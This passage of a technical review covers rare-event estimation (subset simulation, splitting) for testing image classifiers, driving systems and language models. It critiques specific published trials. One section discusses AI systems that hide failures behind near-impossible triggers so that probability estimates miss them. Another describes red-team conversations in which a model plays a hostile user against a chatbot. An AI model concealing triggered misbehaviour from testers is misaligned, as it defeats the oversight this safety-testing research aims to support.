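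If the chains didn't move, each seed would have ten copies. The next cut would keep ten families, and the cut after that would keep one. A final count far below 33 therefore suggests that the chains mix poorly or that failures come from a small part of the input space. The remedies are more moves per sample, better step sizes and a larger N.

### Learned scores that misrank failures

Testers sometimes train a model to predict how close an input is to failure. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Rare-Event Simulation for Neural Network and Random Forest Predictors*, describe a network trained to mark out the failure region of a complicated system. The probability that an input falls in the network's region only approximates the real failure probability, and more sampling does not remove the difference.

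The tester can avoid this part of the error by running the real system at the last level and counting only the inputs on which it actually fails. The learned score then only guides the search, but it can still lead the samples away from some failures. A typical run will miss failures that the score ranks no higher than ordinary inputs. If these make up 20% of p, the run's estimate will be 20% too low, which the usual random error would hide. If they make up 90%, the estimate will be a tenth of p.

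The tester can check the score by holding some known failures back from training and changing them slightly at random. If the altered inputs still score well above ordinary ones, the score probably slopes upwards near those failures. If the score drops back to normal after the smallest change, the chains are unlikely to find that kind of failure. The check also works for scores that were not trained, such as the one in the two-region example, where moving from −4.1 to −3.9 would cut the score from 10 to −3.9.

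### Searching more widely

Several general remedies can be tried on the two-region example, where the right answer is 32 per million.

#### More samples or longer moves

With N = 10,000, the chance of drawing an input below −4 at the first level rises only to 27%. A run with one such draw gives an estimate of about 100 per million, still about three times the true value. With N = 100,000, the chance is 96%, but the first level is then already a plain Monte Carlo test large enough to find the failures.

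Sometimes proposing to flip the sign of x would solve the problem in this example. The standard normal distribution is symmetric, so replacing x with −x preserves it. About a third of inputs above 3.72 are also above 4, and flipping their sign puts them among the failures on the left. The run would then find the left region and give an estimate near 32 per million. This works because the failures happen to lie opposite the samples. Testers can mix several kinds of long move with the usual short ones, but each kind reaches only certain places.

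#### Several scores

A second run that moves towards low values of x would reach the left region in about 4,600 evaluations. Adding its estimate to the first run's gives the right total probability, using about 11,000 evaluations in total. In *System reliability analysis of slope stability using generalized Subset Simulation*, Li, Yang and colleagues adapt subset simulation to hillsides that may slide along several different surfaces, where engineers can list the possible failures but don't know beforehand which ones matter. Someone testing a language model might similarly use a separate score for each kind of harm. In a dissertation, Blandfort proposes deliberately altering the shape of the score and comparing the results.

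Multicanonical Monte Carlo, a related method, divides the range of scores into bins and reweights the sampling until every bin receives about the same number of samples. In the two-region example, it would send some samples to the lowest scores, near −4, which are a short step from the left-hand failures. *A subset multicanonical Monte Carlo method for simulating rare failure events* (Chen and Li, 2016) presents a faster version that gradually drops the low-scoring bins, so it loses some of this protection. Chen and Li designed it for failure probabilities around one in ten billion and found it more efficient than either subset simulation or multicanonical Monte Carlo, the two methods it combines.

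#### Starting from known failures

If a tester added a known failure at −4.1 to the first 1,000 samples, the algorithm would treat it as an ordinary draw and give the same estimate as the lucky run, 1,000 per million.

The tester can use this knowledge correctly through importance sampling. They draw inputs from a normal distribution centred on −4, where about half fail, and weight each failure by how much less likely it is under the original distribution. A thousand draws would estimate the left region's probability with a relative error of about 7%. Plain testing would need more than six million evaluations for the same precision.

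Bai and colleagues extend this to neural networks and random forests (collections of decision trees) with normally distributed inputs. They search for the most likely failure, exclude the part of the space it covers, and repeat until they have every such point. They then sample from a mixture of distributions centred on these points. A single centre is not enough when failures lie in several directions, because a rare sample from an uncovered region can receive a very large weight. The search uses the model's internal parameters, so testers with only black-box access cannot use it.

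Helal and Elvira (2025) avoid that requirement in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*. Their method, subset adaptive importance sampling, replaces the Markov chains with several sampling distributions that shift towards failure as the threshold rises. It assigns each sample to the distribution most likely to have produced it, which makes the distributions less likely to all gather in one place.

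They tested a problem with two inputs and three failure regions, where p is 0.0035. Using six distributions and 200 samples from each per round, they measured a relative error of 2.9% over 100 repeats. A rival method that also used six distributions had an error of 37%. A version of subset simulation based on importance sampling had an error of 73%, but it used only one distribution and so a sixth as many samples per round. They did not include standard subset simulation with Markov chains in the comparison.

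The new method still needed enough distributions, since its error was 21% with only two. Failures with a p of 0.0035 are also not especially rare. Plain testing would need about 340,000 evaluations for a 2.9% error. If the new method took 12 rounds, as in Helal and Elvira's illustrated example, it used 14,400 evaluations, a speed-up of about 24 times. The method also sets its thresholds by score, so it would find the left region in the first example only if one of its distributions happened to start nearby.

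### Failures with an isolated trigger

A system may fail on only a few inputs, while inputs close to those few score no worse than any others. No method that learns only from scores can then be expected to beat plain Monte Carlo testing.

Suppose the input distribution is divided into 1/p groups, each with probability p, and the trigger is equally likely to be any one of them. Until an evaluation lands in that group, every score is the same as it would be for a system without the fault, so the scores don't help the tester choose the next input. With n evaluations, the tester can check at most n groups, so the chance of finding the trigger is at most n × p. Plain Monte Carlo testing comes close to that limit when n × p is small. If the trigger has a probability of one in a million, a tester with 10,000 evaluations has at most a 1% chance of finding it, however they choose the inputs.

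Subset simulation usually does worse than this limit because it makes most of its evaluations near inputs it has already tried. It may also return a precise estimate for a different, less hidden failure. The argument doesn't apply if the tester has a good idea of where the trigger is or can use information from inside the model.

Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where Wu and Hilton worked on low-probability estimation, pursue the second possibility. They hope to use a model's internal workings to calculate the chance of a rare output without observing one. For example, if the output requires several less rare conditions to hold inside the model, a method might estimate the probability of each condition and multiply these probabilities, correcting for any dependence it can detect.

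Critics doubt that estimating failure probabilities is feasible for deliberately hidden failures. An AI system that waits for a particular signal before failing might choose one that has almost no probability under any test distribution. Even a perfect estimator would then return almost zero, and training the model to lower that number would change almost nothing. Long replies are a separate problem because a model can reach the same harmful ending in countless unlikely ways, and there is no obvious way to add up their probabilities.

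ARC responds that the estimate only has to use whatever the model has learned about how likely the failure is, which may be an easier standard to meet than absolute accuracy. The estimates could also be useful in training even if nobody trusted them as real probabilities. Critics reply that what a model "knows" in this sense has no clear definition, and that extracting a belief from a model that conceals it is also a hard problem. ARC accepts that isolated triggers would require more advanced methods than it has proposed so far.

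### Checks to make, in order

The check that takes the least computation is to look at the acceptance rate at each level, the number of different inputs, and whether the threshold has risen. These reveal stuck chains and scores that have gone flat. In the two-region example, a run that misses the left region still passes this check, because its chains work normally on the right.

The tester should then count the surviving seed families, which also needs no further evaluations. In that example, the count exposes the lucky runs, where all 100 failures descend from a single one of the first 1,000 draws and the estimate of 1,000 per million depends on that one draw. Runs that miss the left region still look normal by this check.

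The tester should next repeat the run with fresh first-level draws, because reusing the old seeds would carry over any gap in the original sample. The tester should compare the failing inputs across runs as well as the estimates. Different kinds of failure in different runs suggest that there are others still to find. Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that there are none, because ten runs would all miss the left region 73% of the time.

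The last check, which takes the most computation, is a plain Monte Carlo test at a milder threshold, for example 100,000 draws at the one-in-1,000 level. In the two-region example, the left-hand failures would raise the expected number of inputs above that threshold only from 100 to 103, too small a change to notice. The tester should therefore also count how many of those inputs failed outright. If the run's estimate of 0.29 per million were correct, 100,000 draws would produce an average of 0.03 failures. The true average is 3.2, with a 96% chance of at least one failure. A single failure would be strong evidence that the run had missed something. If there are none, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 30 per million on the total failure probability, regardless of any flaws in the score.

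## Trials on image classifiers and simulated driving

Subset simulation needs little adaptation for an image classifier. An image is a list of numbers that a tester can change slightly, and the margin can serve as the severity score. Small classifiers also run fast enough for billions of plain Monte Carlo tests, so researchers can check subset simulation's estimates against the plain Monte Carlo results.

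In most of these trials, the input distribution is a single image plus random noise. The tester picks a correctly classified image, lets every pixel vary by up to a fixed amount, and treats all the resulting images as equally likely. The failure probability p is the share of these images that the classifier misclassifies. It measures how well the classifier tolerates noise around that one image and does not estimate its error rate on new photographs.

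### Checks against billions of plain tests

*A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) applied adaptive multilevel splitting to neural networks. The first system tested was a small network that takes six numbers describing the paths of two cars and predicts whether the cars will collide. It came with 500 properties that the network should satisfy, each for a limited range of inputs. Formal verification, which proves whether any violating input exists, can settle all 500, and 172 can be violated. Webb and colleagues drew inputs uniformly from each range and used a score that reaches zero when the network violates the property.

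The subset simulation runs used 10,000 samples per level, a level probability of 0.1 and the variant that copies the kept samples, with 1,000 moves per copy. The plain Monte Carlo comparison used 10 billion tests per property.

Plain testing found no violation for eight of the 172 properties, which by the rule of three puts p for each of them below about 3 in ten billion. Splitting found violations of all 172. These cannot be false alarms, because anyone can confirm each violation by running the network on the input. Both methods returned zero for the other 328 properties, but this is not evidence of accuracy, because those properties have no violations.

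For the more common violations, subset simulation and plain Monte Carlo testing gave closely matching estimates. Webb and colleagues measured the bias of subset simulation only where the violation probability p was above about 0.3 per million, because plain testing gave an accurate reference there. For the eight rarest properties, formal verification confirms that violations exist but does not measure how probable they are.

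#### Counting the moves

A plain run took about three minutes and a splitting run about three seconds. These times overstate the advantage of splitting at moderate values of p, where 10 billion plain tests give a far smaller error. They also don't show the number of evaluations, which is 10 million per level (a thousand moves for each of 10,000 samples). The table includes those evaluations and treats the samples as independent after the moves (γ = 0), which favours splitting.

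| Failure probability | Evaluations, splitting with 1,000 moves | Plain tests for the same error | Speed-up | Speed-up with 100 moves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 30 million | 2.8 million | 0.09 | 0.9 |
| 0.00001 | 40 million | 22 million | 0.6 | 5.5 |
| 0.000001 | 50 million | 185 million | 3.7 | 37 |
| 1 in 100 million | 70 million | 14 billion | 200 | 2,000 |
| 1 in ten billion | 90 million | 1.1 trillion | 12,000 | 120,000 |

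With 1,000 moves, splitting needs fewer evaluations than plain testing only when the failure probability p is below about 5 per million. At p = 10 per million, plain testing would reach the same error as splitting in about 0.4 seconds at the speed of Webb and colleagues' plain runs.

They probably used more moves than this network required. At a level probability of 0.1, cutting the number of moves from 1,000 to 100 changed their estimates little and would raise the speed-up about tenfold. At level probabilities of 0.25 and 0.5, the number of moves mattered much more, and using too few biased the estimates.

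#### Larger images and networks

Webb and colleagues then tested classifiers for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), using the margin as the score. On MNIST, 250 moves per sample gave acceptably accurate estimates, and 1,000 gave highly accurate ones. CIFAR-10 needed more moves for comparable results because its images have about four times as many input values. Where failures were common enough for plain Monte Carlo testing to measure, the estimates closely matched those from 5 billion plain tests.

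Their largest classifier had about 2 million parameters and sorted photographs into 100 classes. Memory limits restricted them to 300 samples per level, with up to 2,000 moves each. The results again agreed with plain testing, but the plain runs had only 5 million samples, enough to measure p to within 10% only if p was at least about one in 50,000. At p = 0.00001, splitting with these settings would take 2.4 million evaluations, while plain testing would need about 670,000 for the same error. The agreement therefore supports the method's accuracy on a larger network, but only for failures that plain testing could have measured with fewer evaluations than splitting.

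### A pass-or-fail test with two samples

Tit, Furon and Rousset (2021), in *Efficient Statistical Assessment of Neural Network Corruption Robustness*, turned the algorithm that replaces the single worst sample at each step into a test of whether the failure probability p is below a set limit.

The number of replacements in the ideal algorithm is a Poisson variable with mean −N ln p, so the tester can calculate how many a system with p exactly at the limit would need. With two samples and a limit of 10^−30, the mean is 138, and 99% of runs reach failure within 167 replacements. The network passes if a run makes 167 replacements without reaching failure. With 20 samples, this cutoff rises to 1,470.

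Tit and colleagues applied the test to two classifiers for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. They used 100 photographs per classifier, uniform pixel noise, a failure-probability limit of 10^−15 and 20 moves per replacement. The test averaged between 1,037 and 1,537 evaluations per photograph, and between 50% and 81% of the photographs passed, depending on the classifier and the amount of noise. Plain Monte Carlo testing would need about 3 × 10^15 runs without a failure to support the same limit at 95% confidence.

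Two samples are far too few to estimate p itself. Even in the ideal case, the 95% range at p = 10^−15 would span a factor of about 3,400 in each direction. The pass-or-fail test allows for this random error by making extra replacements, but it still assumes that 20 moves produce an effectively independent sample. With only two samples, every replacement starts as a copy of the other sample. If all its moves are rejected, the threshold stops rising while the replacement count keeps increasing, and the network eventually passes. Tit and colleagues adjust the step size to make this less likely, but a run that does get stuck is still biased towards passing an unsafe network.

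#### Nine wrong passes

They also tested ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, and compared the results with those of a formal verifier. Checking five properties on each of the system's 45 networks gave 225 cases. The test passed every case that the verifier had proved safe, but also nine of the 112 that the verifier had rejected. Its decisions were the same in all ten repeats.

Tit and colleagues attribute the nine errors to violations with probabilities below their limit of 10^−50. This is hard to accept for networks with only five inputs. If the inputs are uniform, a failure region with a probability of 10^−50 and similar proportions in every direction would cover about a ten-billionth of each input's range. The single-precision numbers that neural networks normally use cannot resolve so small an interval. Violations confined to the very edge of the permitted range could have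 practically zero probability, but it seems at least as likely that some runs missed a larger region, which agreement among ten repeats doesn't rule out.

The test treats the network as a black box. A follow-up, *Gradient-Informed Neural Network Statistical Robustness Estimation* (2023), instead uses the classifier's gradients, which show how a small change to each pixel would affect the score. This can make the search more efficient, but it requires access to the model's internals.

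### Failures of explanations

Some tools explain a classifier's decision by highlighting the pixels that influenced it. In *SAFARI*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used subset simulation to estimate how often slight noise makes these explanations misleading. They counted a failure when the label stayed correct but the new map of highlighted pixels had a correlation below 0.4 with the original, or when the label became wrong but the correlation was still above 0.6.

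Searching for altered images that get a wrong label but keep a similar explanation map requires a two-part score. The score measures the classifier's margin until the label is wrong, then measures the similarity between the original and altered images' maps. Starting with similarity would give the search little guidance, because most slightly altered images already have a similar map and the correct label.

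Huang and colleagues checked their method against 100 million plain Monte Carlo tests on an MNIST image, and the two sets of estimates nearly matched. They state that this many tests can accurately measure a probability whose natural logarithm is about −17 or −18. But 100 million tests would produce an average of only four failures at −17 and one or two at −18. The relative errors would be about 50% and 80%, so the check is precise only for more common failures.

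They also compared how many samples each method needs to reach the same error. For one kind of failure on MNIST, with p at about 5 per million, they report 15,000 samples for subset simulation and 11.3 million for plain testing, about 750 times as many. However, they chose to use 250 moves per sample, and each move needs an evaluation. Counting the moves raises 15,000 to about 3 million and reduces the speed-up to about fourfold. The moves can't be left out, because the error formula behind the comparison sets γ to 0, which is reasonable only after many moves.

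For much rarer failures, subset simulation needs far fewer evaluations than plain testing even when the moves are counted. On CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, Huang and colleagues estimate one failure probability at about 2 × 10^−31. Subset simulation would take about 20 million evaluations, including the moves. Plain testing would take nearly 5 × 10^31, which is too many to run, so it can't be used to check the estimate.

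The image-classifier trials use the estimates mainly to compare classifiers and explanation tools. On MNIST, training a classifier against deliberately chosen noise lowered its estimated probability of misclassification from about 3 × 10^−11 to 3 × 10^−37. An error of a factor of a million in either figure would not change which classifier did better, but it would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether the failure probability was below a safety limit.

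### A score learned from failures

The trials so far used scores that researchers designed by hand. In SCARCE, Wang and colleagues learn the score instead. They train an encoder, a network that turns each image into a short list of numbers, so that failing and normal images end up in different regions. The score measures how close a new image is to the failing region. They compared 13 ways to calculate it on 50 MNIST digits, kept the best five, and tested those on 100 other digits with random noise. They got the reference values by running a million plain Monte Carlo tests per digit.

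| Method | Evaluations per digit | Average estimate of p | Average absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional subset simulation | 447,160 | 0.00964 | 0.0057 |
| SCARCE, five learned scores | 660,820 to 714,960 | 0.00402 to 0.00403 | 0.000011 to 0.000015 |
| Plain testing (calculated) | 667,040 | 0.00403 on average | At most 0.00006 |

The evaluation counts are averages per digit, so each version of SCARCE used between 66 and 71 million evaluations in total. Each reference value came from a million plain tests, only about 1.5 times as many as SCARCE used per digit on average.

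The last row shows how accurate plain testing would be with as many evaluations as the most accurate version of SCARCE used. For a digit with p = 0.004, plain testing would have a relative error of about 1.9%. The error in its average estimate over all 100 digits would be at most 0.2%, about the same as the gap between the SCARCE averages and the reference. The trial therefore shows that SCARCE can be accurate, but not that it saves a useful number of evaluations.

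#### Smaller errors than the reference should allow

SCARCE's average error of 0.000011 on individual digits looks too small at first. If every digit had a p of 0.004, the reference values would be off by about 0.00005 on average by chance, so even a perfect independent estimate would not typically come that close to them.

One possible explanation is that a few digits account for most of the failures. If all the failures came from five or six digits, for example, the error in the reference values would shrink to about 0.000011, and p for those digits would be around 7%, which is not rare. The other possibility is that the estimates are not fully independent of the reference values. Wang and colleagues generated their data set with the same plain runs that supplied the reference values, and any shared samples would make the estimates and the reference values agree more closely.

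#### Why the traditional version did badly

Traditional subset simulation overestimated the failure probability p by a factor of 2.4 on average. Wang and colleagues took its settings from SAFARI, including a level probability of 0.1 and a number of moves that had been chosen for studying failures of explanations. They blame the error on a badly set threshold, which led to too many cases being counted as failures.

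The borrowed level probability is standard and probably did not cause the errors. Too few moves would mainly add random error, which should produce both underestimates and overestimates, but overestimates make up about 99% of the total absolute error. This bias suggests that the score's failure threshold did not match actual misclassification, or that the moves did not preserve the input distribution.

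The trial by Webb and colleagues also suggests that traditional subset simulation itself is not at fault. They used the ordinary margin on MNIST, with uniform noise and a level probability of 0.1, and their estimates closely matched plain testing. The 400- to 500-fold reduction in average error that Wang and colleagues report is therefore measured against a faulty baseline. By the calculation in the table, plain testing would have outperformed that baseline by a factor of at least 90.

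Wang and colleagues also count 70 false positives for the traditional version. If these are digits with a non-zero estimate but no failures in the reference test, some of the estimates may be right. A million tests without a failure only show that the failure probability is probably below 3 per million, and subset simulation can detect failures much rarer than that.

#### A test on rarer failures

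An average p of 0.004 is close to the range where subset simulation and plain testing need equal numbers of evaluations. At that p, the standard method with γ = 3 would have a speed-up of only about 1.7. The five learned scores also gave almost the same average, so the trial doesn't show which of them would best guide samples towards failures with a probability of one in a million.

A harder test on MNIST is feasible. When p is one in a million, a reference estimate with 10% error takes 100 million plain Monte Carlo tests per digit. Webb and colleagues ran 5 billion on a small MNIST classifier in about 20 minutes. Less noise would make failures rarer, so researchers could test the same learned scores across a range of known values of p.

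### How far the checks reach

The published estimates extend to far rarer failures than plain testing could check, as the next table shows.

| Trial | Plain tests used as a check | Smallest p they measure to within 10% | Smallest p estimated or used as a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Webb and colleagues, small networks | 5 to 10 billion | About 1 in 50 million | About 10^−109 |
| Tit and colleagues, ACAS Xu | None (formal verifier) | None | 10^−50 |
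| Huang and colleagues | 100 million | 1 in a million | About 4 × 10^−44 |
| Wang and colleagues, MNIST | 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 0.004 on average |

The figures for Webb and colleagues and for Huang and colleagues are cut-offs. A run stops when it reaches its cut-off, even if it has found no failure. Webb and colleagues point out that the method may miss errors rarer than its cut-off, and that p may be the wrong measure when an attacker chooses the inputs. An attacker needs only one input that causes a failure, however improbable under random noise.

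The strongest evidence of accuracy comes from small classifiers with smooth scores and many moves per sample, for failure probabilities down to roughly one in tens of millions. Formal verification provides evidence that splitting can find rarer failures, since splitting found them for all eight properties where plain testing missed them, but a run with only two samples can overlook them. The true value of p at 10^−15 or 10^−30 is known only in artificial cases. Tit and colleagues checked their error rates over 1,000 runs of one such case with a simple linear score, but they could draw each replacement exactly, so the check did not test whether Markov chain moves work.

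### Simulated driving

For pixel noise, the tester can choose a distribution. Realistic traffic is harder to model because the distribution has to reflect how people drive. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of methods for testing automated driving, describes a study that learns this distribution from real-world data. A simulator runs the driving system as a black box and assigns each situation a risk score. Subset simulation uses these scores and adaptive moves to reach increasingly dangerous situations.

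Zhang and colleagues applied subset simulation to lane changes in 2018, and Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha applied splitting to black-box driving systems in 2019. Sinha and colleagues introduced a related method, neural bridge sampling, in 2020. Practitioners told the review's researchers that by 2026 they were already using similar techniques in their own scenario testing. Their main concern was the large number of variables needed to describe a traffic situation.

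Subset simulation can work even with many random variables. Simulating ten surrounding cars that each change their acceleration at random ten times a second for ten seconds requires 1,000 random numbers, and the method has handled structural problems of that size. But those problems had smooth scores and mostly one way to fail. In traffic, a crash may happen because the car ahead brakes or because another car cuts in from the side. A score based on the smallest gap to any car can favour whichever danger develops first, so the method may discard the samples that would have led to the other crash.

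*Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis* (Kanjilal and Bect, 2026) addresses this weakness by choosing the intermediate levels so that each keeps samples in several directions of the input space. The paper demonstrates the method on numerical examples from reliability analysis, not on driving systems. The method may help when different crashes lie in clearly different directions, but realistic traffic would be a harder test.

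*Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) criticises studies that report failure rates or weighted failure scores without statistical evidence that these reflect real-world outcomes. It also describes a set of test scenarios in which only four were distinct. Another 48 came from four logically equivalent test cases and differed only in objects that did not affect how the car drove. Crashes found by Markov chain moves can also be near-copies of each other.

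Checking an estimate by plain Monte Carlo testing is also much slower for simulated driving than for images. If a simulation takes ten seconds, the 100 million runs needed to measure a one-in-a-million crash probability to within 10% would take one machine about 32 years, or a thousand machines about 12 days. The good results on image classifiers only partly replace this check, because a classifier's margin usually changes gradually with pixel noise. A driving system may switch from braking to swerving after a tiny change in another car's position, and its risk score can then jump.

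## Trials on language models: how often prompts trigger a failure

A tester can't change a word as slightly as the brightness of a pixel. Replacing "summarise" with "translate" in a prompt changes the whole reply, and the severity score may jump too. Subset simulation also needs an input distribution that covers edited prompts, and logged messages don't provide one.

Eshra and colleagues get around this by building prompts from normal random numbers. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, change the numbers inside the model instead of moving through prompts. Wang and colleagues focus on the severity score, which they take from the internal state of a judge model. All of these trials vary the prompt, unlike methods that fix one prompt and study the model's random replies to it.

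### Prompts built from random numbers

RARETRAP, the method of Eshra and colleagues, uses a second language model (the surrogate) to turn a list of 200 independent standard normal numbers into a 40-token prompt. Like any language model, the surrogate represents each token by an embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers.

For each of the 40 positions, the program rotates the list of 200 numbers and projects it to a point in embedding space. It stretches the result so that it varies most in the directions where the embeddings of real tokens vary most, adds the average embedding, and picks the token whose embedding is nearest. The program draws a random rotation for each position once and then reuses it, so the same 200 numbers always give the same prompt. A small change in those numbers moves all 40 points slightly and changes the nearest token at some positions.

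This fully specifies the prompt distribution, and the standard component-wise move works on the 200 numbers as it would in a structural problem. The tested model receives ordinary text, so it can be a commercial service whose vocabulary differs from the surrogate's.

The drawback is that the 40 tokens need not form a sentence. The projection also pulls the points towards the average embedding. When embeddings have 4,096 numbers, the points' mean squared distance from the average is only about 5% of that for real tokens, which favours tokens near the average. A different scale would make other prompts common, and Eshra and colleagues leave the choice of scale to later work.

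The trials used two scores. One is the length of the reply, with failure at 20,000 tokens. The other measures repetition. It is 1 minus the product of three fractions, which are the shares of two-token, three-token and four-token sequences in the reply that are distinct. If a fifth of the sequences of each length are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.2³, or 0.992, just above the failure threshold of 0.99.

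#### Open-weight models

Eshra and colleagues tested ten open-weight models, each with two surrogates and both scores, for a total of 40 tests. For eight of the models, one of the two surrogates was the model itself. In each run, the program first tested 200 ordinary prompts. If at least 20 of them triggered a failure, it reported the plain Monte Carlo estimate and stopped. Otherwise, it ran subset simulation with 1,000 samples per level and a level probability of 0.1.

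Sixteen of the 40 tests ended there. Phi-4-reasoning, a Microsoft model, exceeded 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts. The estimates from "as few as 200 evaluations" promoted in the abstract come from plain Monte Carlo testing of common failures, not subset simulation.

Of the other 24 tests, 13 needed two levels, nine needed three and two needed four. The lowest estimate was 0.00041, for repetitive replies from Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model from Alibaba.

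In one run on Qwen3-14B, the thresholds rose from 440 tokens to 645 and then jumped to 20,000, which shows how abruptly the long replies begin. Eshra and colleagues also raised the failure threshold to between 32,768 and 100,000 tokens for four models, and concluded that a reply that fails to stop tends to run on to whatever limit the tester sets. Length is therefore a graded score among ordinary replies, but beyond about a thousand tokens it is almost pass-or-fail. These runs still reached failure because endless replies made up a fair share of the replies longer than a few hundred tokens. If endless replies were a thousand times rarer, the samples might collect among the longest ordinary replies, with no intermediate scores to guide them toward failure.

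#### Two commercial models

Eshra and colleagues also tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 through a commercial interface. They used only the length score and stopped at four levels to limit fees. Both services choose tokens at random, so the failure probability here covers randomness in both the prompt and the reply.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at medium reasoning effort, the estimated chance of a reply of at least 6,000 tokens was 0.00023. At high effort, the estimated chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.00034. Each of these two estimates took 3,700 evaluations. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimated chance of a reply of at least 20,000 tokens was 0.013, from 1,900 evaluations.

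The difference doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more prone to the fault in ordinary use, because the models ran at different effort settings. The provider's safety filter also blocked 73% of the prompts intended for Claude Sonnet, so Claude Sonnet's figures reflect both the model and the filter. In nearly all of GPT-5.4's failures, hidden reasoning used up the whole token allowance, so the user would have received no text.

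#### The saving at equal error

The variance formula shows how much these runs saved, if γ is 3 after the first level. For GPT-5.4, the shares at the two levels were 0.1 and 0.131. The squared relative error is

0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) + 4 × 0.869/(0.131 × 1,000) = 0.0355,

which is a relative error of 19%. Plain testing reaches this with about 2,100 evaluations. The table gives the same calculation for six of the runs.

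| Model and failure | Estimated p | Evaluations used | Relative error | Plain tests for the same error | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, long replies | 0.090 | 1,900 | 10% | 1,070 | 0.6 |
| GPT-5.4, long replies | 0.013 | 1,900 | 19% | 2,120 | 1.1 |
| Nemotron-3.5-Lightning, long replies | 0.0013 | 2,800 | 27% | 10,700 | 3.8 |
| Qwen3-14B, repetition | 0.00041 | 3,700 | 29% | 28,100 | 7.6 |
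| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high effort | 0.00034 | 3,700 | 30% | 33,600 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium effort | 0.00023 | 3,700 | 31% | 45,600 | 12 |

For GPT-5.4, the tester could have learned about as much by sending 2,000 independent prompts. For Claude Sonnet, the gain from subset simulation is roughly tenfold, or about threefold if errors carry over fully from one level to the next. The saving in fees is smaller than either figure because long replies cost more.

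#### Checks on the estimates

Eshra and colleagues compared RARETRAP with plain Monte Carlo in four of the open-weight tests, two for each score. They ran RARETRAP five times independently on each test. In all four, the average of the five estimates fell inside the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval from plain Monte Carlo, as did most of the individual estimates. They claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these comparisons cover and say that estimates for much rarer failures remain unchecked.

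For a fixed prompt distribution, a reply cannot be more likely to reach 100,000 tokens than to reach 20,000. Yet when the threshold was raised, the estimate for Nemotron-Nano-9B rose from 0.0093 at 20,000 tokens to 0.015 at 100,000, and the estimate for Qwen3-14B rose from 0.0039 at 20,000 to 0.0076 at 32,768. If the program used the same random rotations each time, both rises must be sampling error. They are about 1.7 and 2.1 times the standard deviation that γ = 3 implies for the difference between two such runs. Rises of this size could occur by chance, but they give no reason to think that γ is below 3 for these prompts, and the true speed-ups may be smaller than those in the table.

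Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can also bias the estimate and that their program does nothing about them. When they used 100 random numbers instead of 200 on Qwen3-14B, with the model as its own surrogate, the threshold stayed at 275 tokens for two consecutive levels. The repetition run got stuck twice, at 0.19 and 0.58. Their table gives no estimate for either run.

#### How much depends on the surrogate

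Changing the surrogate changes the prompts, and this changed the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude. Nemotron-Nano-9B produced over-long replies to 54.5% of prompts with its own embeddings, but to 0.93% with those of Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model. Mistral-7B's rate rose from 1.9% with its own embeddings to 9.0% with Qwen3-0.6B's.

Comparing models therefore requires a common surrogate, but the result can still depend on which surrogate is used. With Qwen3-0.6B as the surrogate, Nemotron-3.5-Lightning and Qwen3.8-27B had similar rates of repetitive replies, 5.7% and 5.0%. With Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the rates were 0.61% and 0.088%, a sevenfold difference.

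Prompt length also affects the estimate. For Qwen3-14B with the Qwen3-0.6B surrogate, lengthening the prompt from 20 tokens to 80 lowered the estimated chance of an over-long reply from 0.010 to 0.00086. The stretching step can matter even more. On Nemotron-Nano-9B, with the model as its own surrogate, more than half of 100 prompts made with stretching produced replies that reached the length limit. When the same 100 lists of random numbers went through a plain random projection that ignored the shape of the embeddings, the median reply was 592 tokens long, and 95% of the replies were no longer than 843.

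Developers may benefit most from comparing estimates of p before and after retraining the model, with the map held fixed. A tenfold fall would be well outside the random error, but the result would apply only to artificial prompts of this kind.

### A judge's internal state as the score

Harmful replies have no obvious score, unlike over-long ones, so in the second trial of SCARCE Wang and colleagues tried to learn one. They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a chatbot from Meta. Another language model played a hostile user over 20 turns of conversation, and a judge model, Llama-Guard-3-8B, gave each reply a probability of being unsafe. A reply counted as a failure if that probability was above 0.8. The data set has 40,320 replies from 2,016 conversations. Of these conversations, 988 began from a harmful request and 1,028 from a harmless one.

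The score is computed from the judge's hidden state, the 4,096 numbers in its last layer, averaged over the tokens of the reply. A small network compresses these to 64 numbers. Of six kinds of score, the best was the reply's position along the direction in which the compressed lists vary most. Fitting this score requires no labelled failures, although the threshold and the later correction do need them.

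#### Correcting the score's mistakes

A high score is not the same thing as an unsafe reply, so Wang and colleagues estimate how often the score passes a threshold and then correct the result. The correction uses the precision (the share of high-scoring replies that are failures) and the recall (the share of failures that score high):

P(failure) = P(high score) × precision/recall.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 replies are failures and 30 replies score high, 25 of them failures. The precision is 25/30 and the recall is 0.25, so the ratio of precision to recall is about 3.33. Multiplying the high-scoring fraction, 0.03, by this ratio gives a corrected estimate of 0.1, which is the true failure rate.

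When the tester calculates the share of high scores, the precision and the recall from the same replies, the formula returns the failure rate already counted in those replies, whatever score is used. If the score picked 50 replies at random and five were failures, the precision would be 0.1 and the recall 0.05, and the estimate would again be 0.1. The formula adds information only when the tester calculates the correction on one set of replies and applies it to another.

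#### A rare rate made from a common one

In the hostile conversations, 5% to 25% of replies were failures, depending on the turn. To make failures rare, Wang and colleagues assumed that only some users are hostile, from one in ten down to one in 1,000, and that the others cause practically no failures. The reference value is the observed failure rate multiplied by the assumed share of hostile users. With one hostile user in 1,000, it is between 0.00005 and 0.00025.

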